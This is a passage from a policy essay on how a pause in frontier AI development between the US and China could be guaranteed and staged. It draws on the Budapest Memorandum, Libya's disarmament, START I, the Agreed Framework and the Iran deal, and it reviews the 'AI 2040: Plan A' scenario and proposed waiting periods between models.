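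Guarantors would also have to act quickly. Under an Italian proposal for Ukraine that Kates and colleagues describe, guarantors would coordinate their response to an invasion within perhaps 24 hours, by which time an AI-run cyberattack might have done most of its damage. American engineers and defensive AI systems would therefore have to be working in Japan's power companies and banks before an attack. Reiter and Poast's argument about troops applies here too, because the systems would strengthen Japan's defences whether or not Washington later chose to fight. The systems would also be less likely than troops to drag the United States into a war. But Japan would worry that software with enough access to repair a network could also sabotage it.

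A third possibility is for the United States to promise Japan access to its best models on the same day its own government gets them. Japan could check every day whether the United States was keeping this promise, but would find out whether it would honour a defence pact only after an attack. Kates and colleagues doubt that a guarantee of only weapons and money would help Ukraine much, since it would add little to what allies already send. Access would help Japan more, because it would replace some of what Japan had given up by pausing.

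It would also leave Japan dependent on a service that someone else could switch off. In June 2026, Washington shut down two leading models for 18 days for reasons unrelated to any quarrel with an ally. A standing agreement might help a little. White & Case's *Ukraine security guarantees policy planning paper* (2026) recommends one for military aid to Ukraine, which often stalls while politicians argue. Japan would be safer with its own copy of each model, running on chips in Japan, though every extra copy gives spies another place to steal from. If the Americans stopped sending new models, Japan would keep the last one it received, but it would have to restart its own development from far behind.

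Access looks the most useful of the three to a middle power, especially one that was never likely to build the best models itself. Granting it would also suit the leader, which would lose a minor competitor and gain a customer. That is a reason to think the leader would keep the promise, at least until it wanted something from Japan and could threaten to cut off access.

### A leader with no stronger protector

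If the United States paused while China continued, China would have to promise not to exploit any lead it gained. Once it had overtaken the United States, it would have less reason to keep that promise. Other guarantors would help only if China could not obstruct them. In the 2022 Istanbul talks on Ukraine, Russia insisted on being one of the guarantors, with a veto over any help to Ukraine after another attack.

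Allies could promise to defend the United States, as they did after September 11, when NATO helped its strongest member. They could share intelligence and help repair damaged networks. But no ally could restore the American lead in AI, and none has AI systems that would stop an attack by better Chinese ones. American nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, but they might not deter a campaign that disabled American laboratories and networks without killing anyone, because China might doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over it.

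The United States also could not borrow better systems unless an ally kept developing them during the pause. Britain is the obvious candidate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But a British programme large enough to keep up with China would need many American chips and engineers, and Beijing could fairly say that the United States had moved its programme abroad instead of pausing it. China might offer access to its own models after taking the lead, but few American officials would let a rival's software protect the power grid.

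China would be no better off if it paused first. Its one formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which has no frontier AI, and only the United States could lend China better systems.

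## States that disarmed in exchange for promises

Ukraine and Libya both gave up weapons after stronger states offered them something in return. Russia later invaded Ukraine, and NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow their government. People often cite these cases to argue that disarming in exchange for promises is foolish. The cases are also among the closest historical parallels to a first move that a state can't reverse. But Ukraine never had full control of its nuclear weapons, and Libya never had nuclear weapons.

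### The arsenal on Ukrainian soil

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had between them. In *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks on removing them, writes that the arsenal included 176 long-range missiles, designed to hit the United States, and 44 bombers. Russia had already removed Ukraine's other warheads, about 2,500 tactical ones, by May 1992. That month Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, told reporters in Washington that about half of the tactical warheads had gone, then said the next day that all of them had, except those of the Black Sea Fleet.

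Only the Russian president had the equipment and codes to launch the missiles. Kravchuk shared a spoken code with the general who commanded them, and the general was not supposed to obey a launch order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk could therefore block a launch if the general stayed loyal, but he couldn't order one, as the historian Mariana Budjeryn explains in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on her book about the arsenal.

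Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads. American officials had assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the storage bunkers, but learned in autumn 1993 that only Ukrainians did. Russia had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution, but with time and money, Ukraine might have found a way to use the weapons by itself.

Ukraine would have found it hard to keep its nuclear weapons. Soon after independence, senior missile officers spent a day telling officials what a Ukrainian nuclear force would need. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, which for many would end before 2000. Ukraine built excellent missiles, but it could not have made new warheads because it had no test site and could not enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Building that industry would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing.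 The government decided to give up the weapons but kept quiet about the officers' review. Pifer suggests it may have done so because publishing the review would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

### What Ukraine asked for

Ukraine's government wanted protection, payment for the uranium in the warheads, money to destroy the missiles and silos, and a say in how the weapons were destroyed. It did well on the practical matters. On January 14, 1994, Kravchuk, Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton signed an agreement under which Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel of equal value. The United States would help pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. Russia also agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt for the tactical weapons it had already taken, and to let Ukrainian experts watch it dismantle the strategic ones.

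Ukraine sent warheads to Russia and received reactor fuel in return on a monthly schedule, so it had warheads left to withhold almost until the end. A dispute over debt threatened to stop the final shipments in May 1996, but the last two trains left on May 31. The promise of protection couldn't be exchanged in stages like this, because Ukraine would learn whether it would be kept only after the warheads were gone.

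Ukraine proposed a treaty on security guarantees in July 1993, and American officials "pushed back hard", Pifer writes. James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, had feared that every former Soviet republic would ask for the same thing, and had agreed only to repeat promises the United States had already made elsewhere. Neither Bush nor Clinton wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. American officials therefore insisted on the word "assurances", because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies.

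Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance". Before the three countries signed the Trilateral Statement in January 1994, American officials stated for the negotiating record that the word would carry the weaker meaning of the English "assurance", and the Ukrainian and Russian delegations confirmed this. The Ukrainian and Russian titles of the Budapest Memorandum, signed that December, still use a word that can be translated as "guarantees".

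### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on December 5, 1994, and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States the same day. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three nuclear powers made these commitments:

1. They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
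2. They would not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows.
3. They would not use economic pressure to make it serve their interests.
4. They would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used".
5. They would not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.
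6. They and Ukraine would consult if a question arose about these commitments.

Nearly all of these points are promises of restraint. The fourth is the only promise of help, and it doesn't cover a conventional invasion. Even after a nuclear attack, the signatories need only go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The sixth point was very important to Ukraine because it offered a way to settle disputes, but it sets no deadline for consultations and has no provision for cases where they fail or a party stays away.

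### What the signatories did in 2014 and 2022

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and instigated fighting in eastern Ukraine, breaking the first two commitments. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state and that Russia had signed no obligations to it. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, later said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which is true of the fifth commitment but ignores the others.

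On March 5, 2014, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris for the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum required. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not join them. Ten days later, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea. Western governments imposed sanctions and sent aid, but the United States did not approve anti-tank missiles for Ukraine until late 2017.

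In Munich on February 19, 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum. Russia launched a full-scale invasion five days later. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money on a scale the memorandum did not require, but no troops to fight. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar writing in the forum, attributes the American decision not to send troops to fear of nuclear war with Russia.

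Only Russia broke its promises to Ukraine. The United States and Britain had promised very little help and eventually gave a great deal, though too late to prevent the invasion. Robin Möser, another contributor to the forum, calls the memorandum "a profoundly useless document".

### Whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to retake it. Some officials in the George H. W. Bush administration had held a similar view, which looks stronger now. Yuri Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in Ukraine's parliament, believed that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made it safer, because an invader could not be certain they would stay unusable.

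Budjeryn replies that if Ukraine had kept part of the arsenal, "it is doubtful whether it would be a country at all" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft, 2023). It would have lost American aid, its partnership with NATO and Western support for cheap loans in the years when it was poorest. It would also have had to survive the time between announcing that it would keep the weapons and being able to use them, when Fearon's preventive logic would have applied to Ukraine as the rising state. When Ukraine briefly stopped handing over tactical warheads in 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining ones might "be destroyed at their current locations".

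A more moderate criticism is that Ukraine was right to disarm but accepted too little in return. The Strategy Bridge cites a book by Kostenko as a robust argument that a better deal was available. Ukraine could perhaps have got more money or a stronger duty to consult. A real guarantee looks much less likely, because the United States had already refused one and Ukraine's warheads were aging. Pifer adds that few people in Kyiv expected a major war with Russia, and that the talks might have gone quite differently if they had.

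Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their Soviet nuclear weapons for the same assurances as Ukraine, and Russia has not invaded either country. Since the assurances were the same, the different outcomes must be due to what Russia wanted from each country and what it thought it could get.

### Repairing the promise in 2025 and 2026

Ukrainians now want what Just Security calls an "ironclad security mechanism" because Russia has repeatedly broken the Budapest commitments. Security guarantees became a main subject of the peace talks when Zelensky and European leaders met President Trump at the White House on August 18, 2025. Pifer told Kyiv Post that the talks might produce a three-part package. The first part would be enough Western weapons to give Ukraine an army that Russia would not want to fight.

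Under an American peace plan leaked in November 2025, Russia would face a coordinated military response and the return of all sanctions if it invaded Ukraine again. Ukraine would lose its guarantee if it attacked Russia. In January 2026, Ukraine's allies met in Paris and proposed binding commitments to help it after any new attack. Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to station troops in Ukraine once a ceasefire held.

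By November 2026, the American part of Ukraine's security guarantees was still vague. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, told reporters in Berlin that he thought Russia was "comfortable" with a guarantee based on NATO's Article 5. Trump was "open" to one if it served American interests and formed part of a broader package (Arhirova, Hatton and Dazio, *Kushner says he believes Russia is ‘comfortable’ with NATO-like security guarantees*, 2026). Kushner also said that any guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used, but Kyiv had not yet seen a written commitment (Zoria, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that the approval process could delay the guarantee for a long time or prevent it, because Russia would have to agree too (h.ua, *Гарантії безпеки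 для України*, 2026).

| Weakness in 1994 | Proposed repair | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No help against a conventional invasion | A promise modelled on Article 5 | Article 5 lets each ally decide what help is necessary |
| No vote by the US Senate | Approval by Congress | Trump must first find the guarantee in America's interest |
| No penalty for a breach | Return of all sanctions | Governments would have to agree that a breach had occurred |
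| No forces in place | European troops and a stronger Ukrainian army | The Kremlin rejects foreign troops in Ukraine |
| Russia could block action by the Security Council | Guarantors who can act without it | Russia may have to approve the guarantee first |

Approval by Congress would avoid Nixon's mistake of making South Vietnam a promise that Congress had never agreed to. Letting Russia approve the guarantee is risky because Ukraine may lose the guarantee if Russia refuses, but Ukraine would at least know that before it made peace. The veto that Russia demanded in Istanbul in 2022 was riskier because it would have let Russia block help after an attack, when Ukraine needed it.

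The condition that the guarantee must be unlikely to be used is more worrying. Every guarantor hopes never to fight, and a strong Ukrainian army would make that hope realistic. But if Washington will offer the guarantee only when it feels sure that nobody will test it, Moscow might conclude that Washington would not fight.

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, proposes "armed neutrality" for Ukraine. Ukraine would have no binding outside guarantee but would build its own deterrent, with Europe leading the supply of military aid. It would then depend less on the decisions of a future American president. Ukraine would still need its allies to keep sending weapons, but it could check deliveries every month and keep what had already arrived.

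### What Libya gave up

On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Its officials had negotiated secretly with Britain and the United States for nine months. That October, the two countries had arranged the interception of a ship carrying parts for Libyan centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Within months, American planes and a ship took away the centrifuges, uranium, missile parts and a set of nuclear warhead designs that Libya had bought from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Libya crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs and agreed to destroy about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. International inspectors found that Libya had tested only a few centrifuges and had enriched no uranium, so it was years away from a bomb.

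In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004, then restored full diplomatic relations and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. American and British negotiators had also let Muammar Gaddafi's government understand that they wanted a change of policy rather than a change of regime.

Libya never received a formal promise of protection. The closest was a joint letter of June 2006, in which Britain undertook to go to the Security Council if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. Nobody promised to defend Gaddafi against his own people, or not to intervene if they rebelled.

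In November 2009, Gaddafi's government delayed the removal of Libya's last highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and complained that the United States had not delivered the rewards Libya expected for disarming. It let the shipment go a month later, and after six years of disarmament it had almost nothing left to withhold.

### The intervention of 2011

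Protests against Gaddafi began in February 2011 and soon became an armed rebellion. By mid-March his forces were close to Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. On March 17, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Russia and China abstained. French, British and American forces attacked two days later, and NATO soon took command.

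The resolution did not authorise anyone to overthrow the government. But in April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote jointly that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and the bombing continued until he had lost power. On October 20, NATO aircraft struck his convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him.

Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's disarmament a form of aggression, in which the United States had used sweet words to disarm a country before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, also said in 2017 that the lesson of Libya was, unfortunately, "If you had nukes, never give them up."

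Refusing to disarm is good advice for a government that has a working bomb and expects to be attacked. Libya had only crates of parts. It would have needed years to finish a weapon, without help from Khan's network, which collapsed in early 2004. The United States, which had just invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, would have been watching closely. Gaddafi might well have been attacked sooner if he had refused the deal. He still had roughly half of his mustard gas in 2011, and it did not deter his attackers.

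The Western governments could fairly say that they had kept their side of the bargain, since they attacked Libya over a massacre they feared and not over weapons. But this offers little reassurance to the next government deciding whether to disarm, because a nuclear-armed Gaddafi would probably not have been bombed. North Korean officials could see this without believing that the 2003 deal was a trick.

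### Giving up an asset or stopping its growth

A state that pauses AI development gives up less than Ukraine did. After June 1996, Ukraine had no warheads and no way to make any. If the United States paused for a year, it would still have all its models and data centres, and probably more chips than before, and it could resume training within months.

But the value of an AI system depends partly on how it compares with a rival's. By the earlier estimates, the United States has at most five to seven months in which it can reverse its pause and still keep the lead. After that, it still has its models but not the advantage they gave it. A pause that begins as a suspension can therefore end up much closer to a surrender, without the government ever deciding to give something up.

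Some steps would make a pause irreversible much sooner. To prove it was serious, a government might erase its best model's weights, put its chips under a rival's control or disband its research teams. The exchange of warheads for fuel suggests leaving such steps until last and taking each only when something of value arrives at about the same time. Ukraine's experience also suggests not taking them in return for a promise whose worth will become clear only later.

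A middle power might be in a position closer to Ukraine's. Suppose a Gulf state hosts a large data centre whose chips belong to American companies, which can switch them off remotely. Like Kravchuk, its ruler has custody of something powerful but can't use it freely. He could still ask for a lot in return for promising never to build frontier models there, because the United States and China would both prefer to have the matter settled. He would be unwise to think that refusing would make his state an AI power.

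### Promises that name no response

If a promise doesn't specify a response to a breach, the victim has to negotiate one afterward, when it is weakest and friendly states can see how much they could lose by helping. Ukraine spent the spring of 2014 doing this. The violator can also take advantage of the delay.

A penalty also deters less if the agreement doesn't specify it. In the earlier example of inspections, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of being caught rose above one third, but only because the second state knew the penalty. If the agreement requires only consultation, the state has to guess both how large the penalty would be and how likely it is. It may guess too low, as Putin perhaps did in 2022 after the mild reaction to the annexation of Crimea. The 1994 agreement had not specified the severe consequences Russia then faced.

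Threatening penalties in advance does not guarantee deterrence. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though President Biden had threatened severe sanctions in the preceding weeks. Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. A government that expects to gain a decisive advantage in AI might reason the same way and believe that nobody will be able to punish it once it has won.

A useful promise to follow a pause would have to specify at least what counts as a breach, who decides that one has occurred, what happens next and how soon. For example, if inspectors found an undeclared training run above an agreed size, the state that paused first could resume development the same day and, within a week, restore any chip controls it had relaxed. The accused state could dispute the finding but not delay the response. The signatories of the Budapest Memorandum described what they would not do but left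 the other three questions open.

Unlike Ukraine, a state that pauses frontier AI development first can respond to a broken promise without outside help, by restarting its own laboratories. Its threat to do so is more credible than a guarantor's promise, but only while restarting could still restore its lead.

Libya's case raises a problem that a better-drafted agreement on AI development would not solve. Gaddafi's bargain covered weapons and terrorism, but he was overthrown in a conflict over something else. China could likewise stop development when it had promised to, having caught up or edged ahead by then, and use its existing systems in a crisis over Taiwan without breaking an agreement about training. To guard against this, the United States would need a separate promise about how China uses its AI systems, or would have to avoid falling far enough behind to need one.

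## Dividing a pause into steps

Ukraine sent its warheads to Russia by the trainload and received reactor fuel in return every month, so neither country could gain much by cheating on a single shipment. The economist Thomas Schelling described the principle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be the only donor, so perhaps neither pays. If they take turns giving small amounts instead, each can test the other while risking no more than one instalment.

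### When a step is safe

A state that cheats on a step makes a one-off gain, *g*, and loses the cooperation that would have followed. Write *b* for the benefit of each further period of cooperation, and δ for the weight the state gives to the next period relative to this one. The next period is worth δ*b* today, the one after that δ²*b*, and so on. These add up to δ*b*/(1 − δ), so a step is safe when

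*g* ≤ δ*b*/(1 − δ).

If *b* is 1 and δ is 0.8, future cooperation is worth 4, so a state that could gain 6 by cheating on one large step would cheat. If the two sides divide that step into six, each offering a gain of 1 from cheating, then at each step the state does better by keeping its promise than by breaking it.

This assumes that the other side notices cheating at once. If cheating stays hidden for *n* periods, the cheating state gains *g* in each of them, and the largest safe *g* falls to *b*δ*ⁿ*/(1 − δ*ⁿ*). That is 1.78 for two periods, 1.05 for three and 0.69 for four. A step with a gain of 1 is therefore safe if inspectors find the cheating within three periods, but not if they need four. If two states take small steps faster than inspectors can check them, those steps amount to one large step.

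The weight δ also depends on how likely the agreement is to last. Suppose a state would give next year a weight of 0.9 if it were sure the agreement would last, but because of elections and quarrels there is only an even chance that it survives the year. Then δ is 0.45 and the future is worth 0.82, which is less than the gain from cheating on even one small step.

### Last steps and large ones

Cooperation over a series of steps can unravel from the end. If both states know that cooperation stops after the sixth step, neither risks losing future cooperation by cheating on the sixth. Both can foresee this, so cheating on the fifth step puts no later cooperation at risk either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Players in laboratory versions of this game usually cooperate for a while anyway and start cheating near the end.

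The states are more likely to follow the steps if something valuable continues after the last one. A joint pause can provide this, because both states benefit every month it lasts. But if the pause has a published end date, each state will expect the other to prepare for the last month.

Dividing a pause into small steps also fails if one step turns out to be large. Suppose cheating gains a state 1 at five of the six steps, but wins it a decisive advantage worth 100 at the fourth. Future cooperation is still worth only 4, and a state that has won may not need it anyway. The state also has good reason to keep its first three promises, because they earn the trust that it will exploit at the fourth. A record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence that a state will keep the next one when the stakes are much higher.

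### START I's seven years of cuts

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) divided its cuts in long-range nuclear weapons into three phases. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994, after Russia had replaced the Soviet Union as the other main party.

| | Missiles and bombers | Warheads, as the treaty counted them |
|---|---|---|
| Declared in 1990, US / Soviet Union | 2,246 / 2,500 | 10,563 / 10,271 |
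| Limit after three years | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Limit after five years | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Limit after seven years | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Both countries met the final limits on time, in December 2001. They cut in parallel, so neither had to go first. If the United States had met the first limit while Moscow cut nothing, it would have had 11 per cent fewer warheads than Moscow. If Moscow had stopped at the second limit while the United States went on to the third, the United States would have had 25 per cent fewer. In both cases the United States could still have destroyed Russia, so *g* was small throughout.

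Inspectors visited bases, and each side left its cut-up bombers in the open for the other's satellites to photograph. The treaty did not require anyone to destroy warheads, so a state could have put some back on its remaining missiles. The limits stayed in force for eight years after the last cut, which avoided the problem of a last step.

### North Korea's freeze

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, signed in October 1994, followed a crisis over how much plutonium the North had secretly produced. Its main steps were these:

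1. North Korea would freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon under inspection, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.
2. A consortium led by the United States would start building two modern reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs.
3. Before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let inspectors find out how much plutonium it had made in the past.
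4. As the new reactors were completed, it would send its spent fuel abroad and dismantle the old plants.

The first step worked for eight years. North Korea could undo its freeze within weeks, and the United States could stop the next oil shipment, so neither risked much. But the third and fourth steps, which mattered most, had to wait for the reactors. Their target date was 2003, and the consortium didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

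That October, American officials told North Korea that they knew about its secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans admitted it, but Pyongyang later denied having done so. The consortium stopped the oil in November. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted plutonium from 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been under seal since the 1990s, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

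Dividing the plutonium programme into steps did nothing about a uranium programme that inspectors were not watching. When the United States cut off oil shipments as a penalty, it ended the plutonium freeze, the one part of the agreement that worked. Uranium enrichment was probably still years away from producing a bomb, while the fuel rods were ready to use. Supporters of the cut-off could reply that continuing to send oil would have rewarded cheating. A smaller penalty, such as reducing shipments until inspectors had seen the enrichment equipment, might have preserved the freeze, though nobody knows whether North Korea would have accepted it.

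### The Iran deal and its snapback rule

In July 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed to a deal that required Iran to take most of its steps before the other powers lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran shipped out more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. Inspectors confirmed these steps on January 16, 2016, and the other powers lifted the sanctions the same day. Iran had stored the centrifuges and could later reinstall them, but it couldn't reinstall the reactor core. The United States could restore its sanctions with a signature but couldn't recover money that Iran had already received.

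The deal also contained a snapback, a rule that quickly restores earlier penalties when the other side breaks an agreement. Any participant could take a complaint of "significant non-performance" to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it, and then to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them off (Security Council Report, 2025). Crowell's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* points out that any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote. No member could use its veto to block the sanctions, the way Russia had blocked a response over Crimea.

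The whole procedure could take 65 days. That was quick enough for the Iran deal, which was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. A paused AI leader with five to seven months to respond would lose about two of those months before any penalty began.

Snapback gave Iran no useful remedy when the United States left the deal. President Trump withdrew on May 8, 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran could have triggered snapback in protest, but that would only have brought UN sanctions down on itself. Its remaining remedy was to exceed its own limits. It announced that it would begin doing so exactly a year after the withdrawal, according to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons.

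Iran responded gradually, which gave the United States time to return to the deal. The Biden administration opened talks in 2021, but they failed. The original deal had divided Iran's obligations carefully, but its survival depended on who won the next American election, so δ in the step condition was lower than the negotiators had hoped.

The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but nearly all of the Security Council's members said it had given up that right by leaving the deal. France, Germany and Britain triggered it in August 2025, seven weeks before the right expired, and the sanctions returned on September 28 (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports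 that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and that in the quarter before the November 2026 IAEA meeting they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (Al-Monitor, 2026) puts the missing stock of highly enriched uranium at 440 kilograms, enough for as many as 11 weapons if Iran enriched it further.

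A state that restores its sanctions can't take back what its rival gained while they were relaxed. If the United States relaxed its chip controls during a pause, restoring them could stop further shipments but would not recover the chips already in China or erase the models that Chinese companies had trained on them.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The next agreement with Iran put some American concessions first. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and on June 17 Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the fighting. The US Treasury licensed Iranian oil sales until August 21. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium, but the memorandum left the details and any limits on enrichment to 60 days of talks. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges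 to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that members of both American parties criticised the memorandum as a win for Iran, while Vice President Vance insisted Iran got no one-sided benefits.

Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* compares the 2026 memorandum with the interim deal that preceded the 2015 agreement. The interim deal required Iran to dilute half of its most enriched uranium immediately, so the other side would have gained something even if the talks had failed. The memorandum left the stock untouched while the talks went on.

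The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. The memorandum expired in August with the talks deadlocked, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why the US-Iran ceasefire collapsed*. The order of the nuclear steps can't have caused this by itself, because the fighting resumed before the nuclear talks had made any progress. But the failure deepened the disagreement about who should go first. By November, Washington wanted nuclear concessions up front, and Tehran still refused to send its uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

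RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One; The US-Iran Memorandum Risks Permanent Crisis* traces this dispute through decades of diplomacy. Washington wants limits and inspections before it lifts sanctions, while Tehran wants the money before it accepts the limits. Smaller steps reduce how much a state could lose by going first, but one side still has to go first.

| Stage | Who was exposed | What a state could take back |
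|---|---|---|
| START I, each phase | Neither, since both cut together | Warheads in storage, but not destroyed silos and bombers |
| Agreed Framework, freeze for oil | Neither by much | The freeze, but not oil already burned |
| Agreed Framework, dismantling | North Korea would have been | The two sides never got this far |
| Iran deal, before January 2016 | Iran | Stored centrifuges, but not the reactor core |
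| Iran deal, after January 2016 | Both | Sanctions relief and enrichment limits, but not money already paid |
| Memorandum of 2026 | The United States, slightly | The oil licence, but not income from oil already sold |

Reversible steps are the safest to begin with, and the Agreed Framework began with them. But they also let both sides postpone the decisive steps. A pause is less prone to this problem because the halt is the main step, and a state can still reverse it for some months.

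### Plan A

The most detailed sequence for an AI agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* and *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describe different parts of the plan, which together give roughly this order:

1. Each country declares its compute. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones.
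2. All new training runs stop while the governments negotiate. Existing models stay in use.
3. The chips move to licensed data centres, which the other side may audit.
4. Training resumes. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms, and both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

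The plan starts well by Schelling's standard. A country that declares its chips gives away information but no progress, and both countries stop training at the same time. The rising ceiling then gives each of them better AI every year that the agreement lasts, so a country that cheats has something to lose. The plan also removes the American lead. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's designers find China's agreement plausible, because China has similar worries about the speed and dangers of AI and, being behind in the race, would gain from an enforced tie.

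Publishing algorithms is the step that nobody can undo. The United States probably has the better methods, so it would be more exposed. If the agreement then collapsed, China would know everything that American laboratories knew. The plan is therefore designed so that both sides would lose their chips in a collapse. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each country could move to seize the other's data centres, but the owner would destroy the chips first.

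Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, *g* stays manageable for about ten years. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement that this could change if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, because each could then run it in secret on hardware that the other would never find.

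In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan doesn't explain why either state should stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core verification work has not begun or is not on track. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment would take only one or two years to prepare. Even if that is right, a government would still have to trust the inspectors, the rules and the first count of chips.

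The designers take the risk of collapse seriously. They reject a permanent halt partly because treaties don't last, and Astral Codex Ten cites the end of the START treaties and the short life of the Iran deal. They would rather use the time the agreement provides than leave the same race to resume later under worse conditions. But this gives the agreement something like a last step, around 2040, when the governments are certain that AI systems are safe and let them control the nuclear weapons so that neither side can turn on the other. This would solve the last-step problem only if the AI systems deserved that trust.

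Plan A is also designed for two states that already agree. It doesn't cover how the United States should behave if it pauses first and China hasn't responded, though Lifland's proposal to pause before negotiating would create that situation.

### Waiting periods

American companies and lawmakers are now discussing much smaller steps. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait before using a significantly better model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

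Suppose a company has a new model that doubles the speed of its research, and would need 90 days to develop the next one without it. If researchers can use the new model at once, they need only 45 days. If they have to wait 60 days, they do two-thirds of the work at the old speed and the rest in 15 days, for a total of 75 days. The 60-day wait therefore delays the next model by 30 days, while a 14-day wait would delay it by seven. The more the new model speeds up research, the more each day of waiting delays the next model.

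Lifland estimates what such measures would do if they applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, so the two-week delay would follow only if the wait became a lasting rule for the whole field.

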